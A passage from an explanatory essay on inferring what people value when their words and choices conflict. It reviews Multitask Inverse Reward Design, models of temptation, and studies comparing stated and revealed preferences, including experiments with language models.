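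Abi Nader and colleagues' system also takes a weighted average of words and actions. One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it. In the formula given earlier, a nudge suggesting a change of −1 and an equally trusted remark suggesting +1 cancel out. Averaging helped here because it limited the damage that the steering alone would have done, and a driver can always correct the car again. But the researchers knew that the steering was the error because they had shown participants the behaviour to teach. They list the lack of a formal analysis of contradictory inputs as a limitation.

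### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather not decide whether Alice's words or her choices are right. They want the observer to retreat to a wider range of possible reward functions. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts with one reward function inferred from each source and has four steps:

1. Draw a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours. In each simulation, a noisily rational agent pursues the reward function inferred from Alice's words with probability b, and otherwise the one inferred from her choices.
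3. Find the single reward function that best explains the whole set as the behaviour of one noisily rational agent.
4. Repeat with new values of b. The reward functions found in this way make up the range.

For example, if the simulated agents make toast 70% of the time and cake 30%, the result of step 3, at a rationality level of 1, is that toast is worth about 0.85 more than cake. If they make toast only 5% of the time, cake is worth about 2.9 more. In their experiments, the researchers drew b from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so many of the simulated sets came almost entirely from one source.

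MIRD mixes behaviours because mixing the reward functions directly can favour an option that neither function favours alone. Suppose the reward function from Alice's words counts only health, and the one from her choices counts only sweetness. Toast scores 1 for health and 0 for sweetness, cake scores 0 and 1, and an avocado mousse scores 0.9 on both. Adding the two reward functions makes the mousse the winner, with 1.8 points against 1 for each of the others. Now suppose the mousse contains nuts and the toast and cake don't. The two options favoured separately were both nut-free, perhaps for a good reason that neither reward function captured, and adding the functions loses this information.

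Under MIRD, every reward function in the range leads to behaviour that is, on average, a mixture of the behaviours produced by the two original reward functions. Acting on any of them is therefore no worse, by Alice's true values, than acting on the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is modest, since both originals could be bad.

### What a good range should contain

The researchers judge MIRD and its rivals by four desiderata:

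- **Either source may be right about each feature.** Alice's words may be right about food and wrong about coffee, while her choices are the reverse. The range should include every combination that takes each weight from one source or the other.
- **Intermediate trade-offs are possible.** If the sources disagree about how much one thing is worth in terms of another, the range should include the values in between.
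- **Agreement is informative.** If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the range should too. A robot needn't ask whether to use soap on the dishes if both sources favour soap.
- **Neither behaviour dominates.** Both behaviours should appear about equally often, even if one source happens to use larger numbers.

They illustrate intermediate trade-offs with an assistant that books flights. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant represents as a penalty of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour. In the past she has usually chosen cheap flights, which it represents as a penalty of 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. Her words therefore imply that an hour is worth $9 to her, and her choices imply about 11 cents. Working out which flight is best at each value of an hour gives this table:

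| Price | Duration | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9 hours | Less than $0.25 |
| $2 | 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6 | 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9 | 1 hour | More than $3 |

An assistant that considered only the two original reward functions would offer her the nine-hour flight or the one-hour flight. It might never mention that she could save four hours for one extra dollar.

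The researchers compared MIRD with five simpler methods and with a variant of their own, MIRD-IF. The variant simulates agents that pursue every feature-by-feature combination of the two reward functions, instead of only the two originals.

| Method | Either source right about each feature | Intermediate trade-offs | Agreement is informative | Neither behaviour dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two reward functions | No | No | Partly | No |
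| Multiply them as bell curves | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Blend them in varying proportions | No | No | Partly | Roughly |
| Pick a feature-by-feature combination at random | Yes | No | Weakly | Yes |
| Blend all such combinations | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Roughly |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Yes |

"Partly" means the method keeps the shared behaviour if the sources agree on all of it, but may lose it if they agree on only some aspects, as with the nuts. "Weakly" means it keeps the behaviour only if every feature-by-feature combination also leads to it.

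No method can have every property, because if either source may be wrong about any feature, a behaviour that both sources favour may also be wrong.

### Results in a simulated kitchen

The researchers tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen. A robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it can't reverse any of these steps. Because it may know more later, it tries to act in ways that leave it able to pursue any reward function in its range.

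In one test, one source favoured toast and the other favoured cake, so the best action was to make dough and stop. The researchers kept the reward for toast at 1 and varied the reward for cake from 0.01 to 0.7. The robot that added the reward functions always made toast, because toast had the larger reward. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to make toast for this reason, but they sometimes did nothing because step 3 had given dough a negative value.

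In another test, both sources favoured cake, with rewards of 1 and about 0.1. The robot baked the cake under every method except the one that multiplies bell curves. With a standard deviation of 1 for each source, that method's combined estimate was 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71. That leaves a 22% chance that cake is bad, so the robot refused to bake. This is the opposite of the mistake about Alice, where the same method made the robot far too confident. Both mistakes happen because the width of the combined curve doesn't depend on whether the sources agree.

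In a third test, one source gave cake a reward of 3 and toast a reward of 0, the other gave the reverse, and both gave pasta a reward of 1. MIRD made dough, since each source gave its highest reward to something made from dough. MIRD-IF kept the flour, because pasta is the best meal if both of those high rewards are wrong. Which robot behaved better depends on how likely it is that both are wrong, which the experiment can't show.

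These results show that the methods behave as the theory predicts, but they come from a toy environment with mostly hand-written reward functions and no human participants. A test with real people would also need a way to check whether the inferred values are correct. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), which compares written instructions with choices as ways to tell an AI agent what one wants, warns that a divergence between the two complicates evaluation, because the person's true preferences may be unclear.

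### The cost of caution

A robot that makes dough and waits for more information has kept its options open, but Alice still has no lunch.

Suppose the right meal is worth 1 to her and the wrong one is worth 0. If the robot is 50% sure what she wants, asking her is worthwhile as long as avoiding the interruption is worth less than 0.5 to her. If it is 90% sure, that threshold falls to 0.1. A robot that has good reason to be 90% sure, but drops to 50% whenever her words and choices differ, will ask many questions that aren't worth her time. When the decision can't wait, it may make a worse choice because it ignored evidence it already had.

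Such caution also doesn't protect against errors that words and deeds share, such as those caused by pressure from friends. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the more the observer learns from agreement between the two sources, the less protection there is when both are wrong. And because step 3 assumes noisy rationality, the range never includes Alice's mirror image.

### Asking the person

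If a conflict leaves the observer unsure, the natural next step is to ask about it. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) presents a system designed to do this in public consultations. The paper uses a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, where 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policy options and 876 of them also gave a written reason for at least one choice.

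The researchers estimated how each person ranked five values, such as cost-effectiveness, self-determination, and nature and landscape. To estimate the ranking from choices alone, they listed the values relevant to each option, then scored each value by adding up the points of the options it was relevant to. When a person's written reasons conflicted with this ranking, the researchers gave priority to the reasons. For example, if someone supports a solar subsidy listed as relevant to sustainability but explains the choice only by its cost, the method stops counting that choice as evidence that they care about sustainability.

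They defend this priority with Samuel Scheffler's philosophical claim that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deliberating. If a person's values shaped a considered choice, those values should appear in the reasons they give. This is a normative assumption, and it is more plausible for choices about energy policy than for choices about cake, because people explaining why they chose a snack may well be making up a reason afterwards.

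Two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. On the comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the best combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. That sounds like a strong result for listening to people, but there are reasons to discount it:

- The evaluators agreed on only 45% of the comparisons they both made.
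- The choices-only method was a weak rival. It treated cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six options, so it ranked cost-effectiveness first for everybody, whatever they chose.
- The reasons alone did almost as well as the combination, so the choices added little.
- The evaluators had read the reasons too, and may have given them priority for no better reason than the system did.

The second part of the system selects the people whose choices and reasons conflict most and asks them whether it has interpreted their reasons correctly. Their answers then help to train the language model that interprets everyone else's reasons. In the test, this worked no better than selecting people at random. One problem was that the system tended to pick people who had written very little. A ranking based on one or two reasons is mostly ties, so it looks very different from a ranking based on choices. The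 researchers also simulated the answers, using labels that annotators had already given to the survey, so the test shows little about how people respond when confronted with an inconsistency.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked people about such conflicts. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news, and compared what these people said they wanted with how they behaved in a mock feed. Of the 38 who passed the other checks, 34 showed a gap. They interviewed people from this group and analysed 20 of the interviews. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources, and they blamed feeds that rank posts by engagement.

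That explanation may be right, but it is also flattering. To reduce the pressure to look good, the researchers asked participants to build a feed for an imaginary person instead of themselves. Participants found these feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and the feeds contained higher-quality news. Asking about another person makes the answers more candid, but it also changes the question. The feed I would build for somebody else is evidence of what I approve of, which may not be what I would want to read on the bus.

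Asking Alice about a conflict between her words and actions can correct a misunderstanding or reveal that she thought the cake was healthy. But her answer is also speech, so if the observer suspected that she said "toast" to impress people, they have the same reason to doubt her reply to "Do you really want toast?"

### Two sets of preferences

Some researchers accept that words and deeds both express something real. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

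They model a user of an online platform as having two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 is thoughtful and looks ahead. The user views one item at a time, and the model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, as long as it still wants more.
- W is the value of doing something else instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
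- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves on to the next one without thinking.

The expected number of items viewed and the expected benefit to system 2 are

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both lines, the first term covers the time when system 2 wants to be on the platform, and the second covers the time when only system 1 keeps the user there. Suppose v = 3 and W = 1. A platform with q = 0.8 and p = 0 holds the user for 5 items and gives a benefit of 10. A platform with q = 0.5 and p = 0.75 also holds the user for 5 items but gives a benefit of only 1, so session length alone cannot distinguish the two.

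As the second platform becomes more tempting, sessions grow longer until p reaches 0.8, where the user views 6 items and the benefit is zero. Beyond that point, system 2 decides not to visit. A company that tracked only viewing would see engagement rise steadily until its heaviest users suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

The conflict between words and deeds lets the company measure temptation, which it could not see before. If users of the second platform say they wanted to view 2 items but viewed 5, the 3 unwanted items equal p/(1 − p), so p, the measure of temptation, is 0.75. The company gets this number by assuming that system 2 answers the survey and that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. Kleinberg and colleagues state the second assumption openly. Someone who thinks people are too hard on themselves about harmless fun could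 use the same equations but treat system 1's preferences as the actual ones.

Another approach distinguishes three kinds of preference. Liking is the pleasure of an experience, wanting is the pull that makes someone seek it out, and approving is the judgement that it fits their goals or their idea of themselves. An observer might estimate liking from facial expressions, wanting from choices and approving from statements, and then combine the three by a rule. The dieter shows how much depends on the rule. The scores here are invented:

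| | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the cake and eats it | 8 | 9 | −8 | 3.0 | −8 |
| She sees the cake and refuses it | −4 | −6 | 8 | −0.7 | −6 |
| She never sees the cake | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 | 0 |

A friend who goes by the average should offer her a slice. One who goes by approval alone should let her see it and refuse it, and one who wants to avoid the worst conflict should hide it.

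More elaborate rules can give a higher score to an option that is worse in every way. Suppose a rule uses the lowest score if it is below −5, otherwise approval if that is negative, and otherwise the average. An option that scores −4 for liking, −4 for wanting and 0 for approving gets −2.7 overall, while one that scores −4.5, −4.5 and −0.5 gets −0.5. Even the simple average depends on the units, since doubling every score for wanting would double the influence of the dieter's impulses. The observer could ask her how she would like the three combined, but her answer is likely to reflect what she approves of.

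### Is there one reward function to find?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the more basic objection that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some of those values may have no common scale. On this view, Alice thinks about health when she talks to a friend and about sweetness when she is at the counter. There may be no fact about whether her words or her choice is correct, because neither is an inaccurate measurement of some number inside her.

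One could keep the single reward function by letting it vary with the circumstances, but that repeats the greedy decomposition, with toast worth more in conversation and cake worth more at the counter.

Comparing words with deeds doesn't require a complete reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests representing a person's values by several numbers, or by ranges, instead of a single score. If fresh cake is as healthy as stale cake and tastes better, Alice can prefer it without deciding how much taste she would give up for health. Her words and deeds may agree on many comparisons like this, even if there is no answer to whether toast is better than cake. The paper also accepts that learning a reward function is suitable for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against one another. Booking a flight is probably one of these tasks, since Alice has to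 decide roughly what an hour is worth in order to pick one.

This reply keeps much of the practical advice behind MIRD but changes what the range means. Further evidence should narrow the range if Alice has one true reward function. If she doesn't, the range may never narrow, and a robot that makes dough while waiting to find out what she really wants could wait forever. Asking her a question may also cause her to form a new preference.

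Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, show how words can be useful even if they don't express the same reward function as deeds. They assume only that the same hidden traits, such as caution or a taste for leisure, influence both. If one job-seeker reports a 90% chance of accepting every job, and another reports 90% for well-paid jobs and 10% for the rest, both may be exaggerating, but their answers still show that the second cares more about pay. Researchers can therefore use the answers to sort people into types, then compare actual choices within each type.

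They applied this to an American survey that asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor, and later recorded what happened. People's answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual choices implied a smaller effect, especially for those close to retirement age, and the combined estimates were close to those from actual choices. If the answers did capture the relevant traits, people's mistakes in predicting or reporting their own behaviour distorted the estimates from statements more than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people distorted the estimates from actual choices.

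The method estimates only what people would do, which avoids the problem of deciding whether their words or deeds are right. A government needs this kind of estimate to forecast how many people will retire. In Alice's case, the method would better predict that she will eat the cake, accounting for any weakness of will that leads her to it, but her friends would still not know whether to serve it.

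## How well do people's words predict their choices?

A café deciding how many cakes to bake needs to predict what Alice will order, but it doesn't need to settle whether she really prefers toast. Researchers can test such predictions by asking people what they want, watching what they choose, and counting how often their answers correctly predicted their choices.

### Written instructions and past choices

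The economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang ran a test of this kind in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Their 267 American subjects first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. They could look back at their own choices as they wrote, and they had reason to take care because the agent's choices could determine their bonus. Finally, the subjects made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions.

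For each subject, one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received the 13 earlier choices and another received the written instructions. Both then predicted the new choices.

| Evidence used to predict the new choices | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote after seeing the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
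| The 13 choices | 74% |
| The 13 choices, using a standard economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

Claude could score 65% without any information about the subject because some lotteries are better than the alternatives by almost anyone's standards. The instructions added six percentage points and the choices added nine. As few as two earlier choices from the harder questions helped as much as the instructions. Even with perfect knowledge of someone's values, Claude would not score 100%, because noisily rational people sometimes pick the option they value less.

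Ellis and Huang conclude that the gap between 71% and 74% exists mostly because people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. Their main evidence is that the instructions Claude wrote did about as well as the choices. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the subjects' own and used words such as "expected" and "value" far more often. The gap was also smaller for subjects whose instructions resembled Claude's, but this resemblance explained only about 1% of the variation.

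The result shows that a written description can contain nearly all the useful information in the choices. However, Claude wrote its descriptions from those choices, including any mistakes. Suppose a subject believes in taking the higher average payment and writes this down, but then gets nervous and takes the safer lottery. The description "prefers safe options" will predict the next nervous choice better than the subject's own description, even though the subject wrote exactly what they believed. The experiment therefore can't show whether a subject described their wants badly or made choices that didn't match them.

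The same problem affects the finding about Allais-type patterns, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. (The probabilities come from the experiment, but the prizes are invented.) The second pair offers the same prizes with both chances divided by four. According to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, this should not change which option is better.

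Subjects had four opportunities to show a reversal like this, in either direction. For those who showed none, instructions and choices predicted about equally well. With each reversal, predictions from instructions were 4.1 percentage points less accurate, but predictions from choices were only 2.6 points less accurate. Ellis and Huang suggest that subjects who showed reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But if the reversals are mistakes, choices may predict better because they contain the mistakes. People disagree about which answers to such problems are rational, so the accuracy figures can't show which interpretation is right.

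Subjects were also poor judges of which method served them better. Their choices predicted better for 46% of subjects, their instructions predicted better for 28%, and the two methods tied for the rest. The researchers asked each subject to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better agent, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most subjects picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

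### When the instructions and the choices disagreed

Claude's two predictions differed for 25% of the new choices. Each choice had only two options, so exactly one prediction was right in each of these cases. We can therefore use the overall scores of 74% and 71% to calculate how often each prediction was right when the two differed.

| | Prediction from instructions right | Prediction from instructions wrong |
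|---|---|---|
| Prediction from choices right | 60% | 14% |
| Prediction from choices wrong | 11% | 15% |

When the two predictions agreed, they were right 80% of the time (60 out of 75). If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong only about 7.5% of the time instead of 15%, and agreement would have justified more confidence. Some shared error is expected because the same language model made both predictions and some of the subjects' choices were probably erratic.

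When the prediction from choices and the prediction from instructions disagreed, the one from choices was right about 56% of the time (14 out of 25). Ellis and Huang then showed Claude both kinds of evidence, and in these cases it sided with the prediction from instructions 67% of the time. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, did so in 49% of its own cases of disagreement. If Claude had sided with one or the other at that rate regardless of which was right, it would have been correct in only about 48% of these cases, compared with 56% if it had always followed the choices.

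The researchers think the two models differ because Anthropic's training prioritizes users' stated goals and OpenAI's doesn't in the same way. This is a guess, since they didn't vary the training. But the two models did resolve the same kind of conflict differently when nobody told them which source to trust.

### Tastes in reading

The lottery instructions were about the same kind of choice subjects would make. People often describe their tastes more generally, and such descriptions may be less useful. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people about their reading, including their favourite genres and how much they cared about rich characters or surprising plots. Each person then read 100 pairs of short extracts, mostly from fiction and poetry, and marked which they preferred. The researchers tried to predict these preferences from the survey answers, from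 the person's other choices, and from both.

| Evidence about the person | Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 choices | Language model | About 56% |
| 5 choices and the survey | Language model | 59.2% |
| The survey | Language model | 61.4% |
| A profile written from 90 choices | Language model | 61.4% |
| The same profile and the survey | Language model | 61.3% |
| 90 choices | Model trained on that person alone | 75.7% |

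The survey answers, which came with some demographic information, helped a language model that had seen only five choices but added nothing to a profile based on 90. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use, and the 75.7% in the last row seems to confirm this.

That figure is probably too high. The researchers trained the model in ten rounds, tested it after each round on the same ten or so choices, and kept the best score. Someone who answered ten such questions by tossing a coin, and did this ten times, would get a best score of 7.4 out of 10 on average. Successive training rounds resemble one another more than coin tosses do, so the inflation should be smaller, but it could still be large. A simpler method that did not select its best score predicted 62.4% from the same 90 choices, barely better than the language model did with the survey.

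The survey's 61.4% may also overstate how much the survey helps to predict people's choices. A language model given no information about the readers predicted which extract the majority would prefer about as well as the best trained model, which was right 67.7% of the time. Some of the language model's success with individuals may therefore come from predicting what people generally like.

Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may have missed what mattered to readers, that 60 people may have been too few, or that the survey answers may have contradicted the choices. The first explanation seems plausible, because it is hard to predict which of two 150-word extracts someone will prefer from their saying that rich characters are very important to them.

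### What people say they would pay

Researchers have much more evidence about how much people say they would pay. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay when nothing is at stake and what they are willing to pay when the purchase is real. To measure the real amount, researchers often ask people to name a price and then draw another price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the one a person named, they have to buy the product at the drawn price. Naming too high a price could make them overpay, and naming too low a price could make them miss a good deal, so their best strategy is to name the most they would really pay.

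Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that people overstated how much they would pay by 21% on average. In 16 of 115 comparisons, people understated it. Reviews that cover a wider range of goods find larger effects. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies, and the press release about their work is titled *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018).

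How much people exaggerate varies with the type of product and the way the survey asks. If everyone exaggerated by 21%, a researcher could still predict their spending very well by dividing every answer by 1.21. Schmidt and Bijmolt estimate the bias at 9% when a survey asks people directly what they would pay for everyday goods. They estimate it at 40% for speciality goods, which people search for with more effort, when researchers infer the amount indirectly from hypothetical choices between products. If the survey's figure is $120, the best estimate of the real amount is therefore about $110 in the first case and $86 in the second. Many marketing researchers had expected the indirect method to be more accurate because it resembles shopping.

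Warning people about hypothetical bias before they answer is a popular remedy, but the results are inconsistent. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga examined twelve articles that tested such warnings. Three found that the warnings worked, and four had mixed results.

Hypothetical answers may predict the direction of a change in behaviour better than its size. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compares the results of five field studies, which tried to influence people's behaviour, with responses to hypothetical versions of the same situations.

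### What people say they will do

Many studies in health psychology compare people's intentions with their later behaviour. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 92 studies of exercise, with 47,548 participants, and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour. If half of a group intended to exercise and half did, this would mean that about 70% of those who intended to exercise did so, compared with about 30% of the others. Predictions based only on intentions would then be right about 70% of the time.

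The correlation between what people say and what they do varies with the behaviour. *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior* gives 0.30 for saving energy. Some of the behaviour in that analysis was self-reported, so the correlation is partly between one statement and another.

Another common finding is that about half of the people who intend to do something don't do it. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)* cites an estimate of 47%. How well intentions predict behavior also depends on what people without the intention do. Suppose half of a group intends to get a vaccine, 53% of those people get it, and only 10% of the others do. The correlation between intention and vaccination is then about 0.46, and people who say they won't get the vaccine are much more predictable than people who say they will, since 90% of the first group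 do as they say and only 53% of the second do.

A correlation also doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour, since people who already exercise tend to say they intend to. Experiments that change people's intentions provide better evidence. According to *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, medium-to-large changes in intention lead to only small-to-medium changes in behaviour.

None of this shows that people are insincere about their values. An intention is partly a forecast, so someone who values exercise but knows they rarely do it could honestly say that they don't intend to go to the gym this week. Their prediction would be correct, but an observer who took it as a report of their values would wrongly conclude that they don't value exercise.

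### How the format of the question matters

The measured match between words and choices also depends on which answers researchers allow. Recent work on language models shows this clearly, because researchers can ask the same model the same questions in several formats.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. It compared how each model ranked the values in the abstract with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. It then varied whether the model could give a neutral answer, such as "Depends".

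| Where the model could answer neutrally | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely, and was about 0.2 for the largest Llama 3.1 model |
| In the abstract questions only | Higher for most models, and about 0.7 for the same Llama model |
| In both | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. If a model has no clear preference between two values, forcing it to pick one adds an almost random answer. Allowing "Depends" avoids this. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many did so for most of them, which left too few choices for a reliable ranking. The correlation of 0.7 therefore measures how well the models' stronger abstract preferences match their forced choices, and the figures near zero don't show that the models contradicted themselves.

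Forcing a choice doesn't always work either. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, told three language models to answer general questions with one of two options. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still gave neutral answers 84% of the time on average, so the researchers left it out of their comparison.

Surveys of people can have the same problem. Suppose the dieter doesn't care whether she eats pears or plums, but a survey makes her choose one. Her answer will match what she buys about half the time. The mismatches will look like a conflict between her words and her deeds, although she has no preference between the two fruits.

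### What choices cannot settle as a standard

The studies of lotteries, reading and prices all judge people's words by their choices. Ellis and Huang call the second set of lottery choices the "ground truth". Schmidt and Bijmolt call real payments a "clear benchmark" because they reflect what people actually think a product is worth. This makes sense for a shop setting a price. But a study that scores statements by later choices can't show whether the statements or the choices are better evidence of a person's values, because it assumes the choices are better.

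Suppose Alice always says she prefers toast, but picks cake eight times out of ten. An observer could use either her past choices or her past statements to predict her next choice or her next statement.

| Evidence | Correct about her next choice | Correct about her next statement |
|---|---|---|
| Past choices, which suggest cake | 80% | 0% |
| Past statements, which suggest toast | 20% | 100% |

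Choices predict better in the first column, and statements predict better in the second. The numbers are the same whether she gives in to temptation at the counter or says "toast" only to impress people, so predictive accuracy can't show which source reflects her values or rule out a degenerate decomposition.

Real payments can also differ from values for more ordinary reasons. Schmidt and Bijmolt point out that people can't spend money they don't have, so a low bid for an expensive product may reflect a small budget. They also found that the measured bias was about 20% larger in studies that held practice auctions before the real ones. If the practice affected people's real bids, then the benchmark depends on how researchers measure it. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* calls it an "oversimplification" to treat real payments as people's real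 values. The paper adds that real payments have predicted market behaviour better in some studies, but this doesn't show that they match people's values.

In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap in hypothetical and real aversive choices*, people bid more to avoid eating unpleasant foods when the bids were real than when they were hypothetical. There are two possible explanations, and the difference between the bids can't show which is right. People may have underestimated how much they would dislike the food when the bids were hypothetical, in which case the real bids are the better guide to their values. Or the prospect of eating it may have made them panic and offer more than they would later think sensible.

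Asking people about their plans can also change their later choices, which researchers use to judge how accurate the stated plans were. The small effect that Wood and colleagues found fell to 0.15 standard deviations when they allowed for studies that had probably gone unpublished. Even this smaller effect means that some statements look more accurate than they would if asking had no influence on people's choices.

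Lotteries probably avoid some of these problems. Few people choose a lottery to impress their friends, and the choice involves little immediate temptation. The choices of Ellis and Huang's subjects may therefore have been close to their values, apart from any errors in reasoning about the odds. An agent that orders Alice's lunch has less reason to trust her past choices over what she says she wants.

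## Why must the link between speech and values be assumed?

Someone who doubts the dieter when she says that it is raining can look out of the window. Someone who doubts her when she says that she would rather have fruit has no such check. The argument that the observer must assume something about her report has four steps:

1. A report of a value is true if it matches the value. Checking it therefore requires some other way of finding out what the speaker values.
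2. Another report, from her or from anyone else, needs checking for the same reason.
3. Her choices reveal her values only to an observer who already knows something about her planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.
4. The workings of her brain reveal her values only to an observer who already knows which parts of it represent values.

Wherever the observer starts, they have to trust something they haven't checked. The dieter may always tell the truth about her values, but no amount of checking could establish this without an initial assumption. The observer can still choose what to trust, and some choices are much better than others.

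### Reports about reports

In his later *Normative assumptions* post, Armstrong gives two statements, "I am not racist" and "I am telling the truth in the previous statement". If the speaker is lying in the first, they have the same motive to lie in the second. If they are wrong about themselves, they will sincerely confirm that they were telling the truth. So the second statement is least useful when the speaker is lying or mistaken, which is when an observer needs it.

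The labels in a database of lies raise the same problem, whether the speakers or other people supply them.

Questions about sincerity can still help. In his first *Normative assumptions* post, Armstrong suggests asking people whether the regret that they or others express in a given situation is likely to be genuine. The dieter may not want to admit that she disliked her aunt's cake, but she may agree that people flatter their aunts. The general question is less embarrassing, so she has less reason to lie. The observer still has to trust her answer, though, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

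Armstrong's own proposal is to choose some categories before interpreting any answers. Researchers would first pick out the emotions, and the stories people tell about themselves, that seem to matter most. They would train an AI system to recognise these, and only then let it learn from people's statements. He illustrates why such categories matter with three situations in which something sways how much a person will pay:

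- The person has just heard a random number.
- The seller has insulted or complimented them.
- The seller has insulted or complimented them, and the whole world will see what they decide.

Armstrong counts the first influence as a bias, the last as perfectly rational, and the middle one as in between. The change in price could be identical in all three cases, but we classify them differently depending on whether we think the influence is the kind of thing people care about. One commenter on the post adds that someone who greatly enjoyed being swayed by random numbers might pay extra for the experience, as other people pay for a film.

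He anticipates the objection that recognising emotions also depends on labels from people, and he accepts it. He replies that everything researchers train an AI system on comes from human answers, but some kinds of answers work better than others. That seems right, although he offers no test of whether emotion labels work better.

### A thank-you and a private remark

People are more truthful on some occasions than on others. Armstrong asks whether the person expressing regret is speaking privately, or to a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the present. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he expects a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer to be more truthful than a worker with an insecure job speaking on stage to the whole office.

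The choice of occasion can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the dieter's aunt serves her cake, and she says, "Cake is just what I wanted." On the way home she tells a friend, "I'd rather have had fruit," and stops to buy some. With a single planner for speech and action, two explanations fit everything she did. (This derivation is original, and uses the same signs as the earlier ones.)

| | Sensible explanation | Mirror image |
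|---|---|---|
| Prefers | Fruit | Cake |
| Planner | Competent | Anti-rational |
| Buys fruit | On purpose | By mistake |
| Praises cake to her aunt | Tries to mislead her and succeeds | Tries to mislead her but tells the truth |
| Tells her friend she prefers fruit | Tries to be honest and succeeds | Tries to be honest but says something false |

She has the same motives for honesty in both columns, but every report that is true in one is false in the other. An observer who trusts private remarks will conclude that she likes fruit and shops competently, while one who trusts thank-yous will conclude that she likes cake and bought the fruit by mistake. The rules "trust private remarks" and "trust thank-yous" are about equally long, so a simplicity prior favors neither. Most of us would trust the private remark, but only because we already know a lot about how people speak in private and when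 they thank someone.

A realistic truthful-report assumption would need many such distinctions, because even private remarks can be insincere, for instance when friends are competing to sound healthy. These distinctions weaken the simplicity prior's support for the sensible explanation, even if the observer trusts what people say on the right occasions. The prior favoured that explanation because its remaining rivals needed extra rules about which part of the person to reverse. If a rival needs five more bits than the sensible explanation, and each bit halves the probability, the odds against the rival are 32 to 1. If the sensible explanation then needs four more bits to specify when people are being polite, the odds fall to 2 to 1.

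Armstrong says the position is "not completely hopeless", because it still helps somewhat to assume that stated regret is often correct. If a person's reports of their values are true on eight occasions out of ten, in the mirror image they are true on two out of ten. An observer can therefore exclude the complete mirror image by assuming only that most such reports are true, without specifying which ones.

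This weaker assumption doesn't identify which reports are false. If two reports out of ten are false, they could be any of 45 pairs, and the observer may care about one report in particular. Someone who has to flatter the people around them might also say more false things than true ones about what they want, and the assumption would then lead the observer to conclude that they want the opposite. Under this assumption, what people say is therefore fairly good evidence of whether they generally pursue what they want, but poor evidence of what they wanted on a single occasion, such as whether they liked the cake.

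### Lies about facts and lies about values

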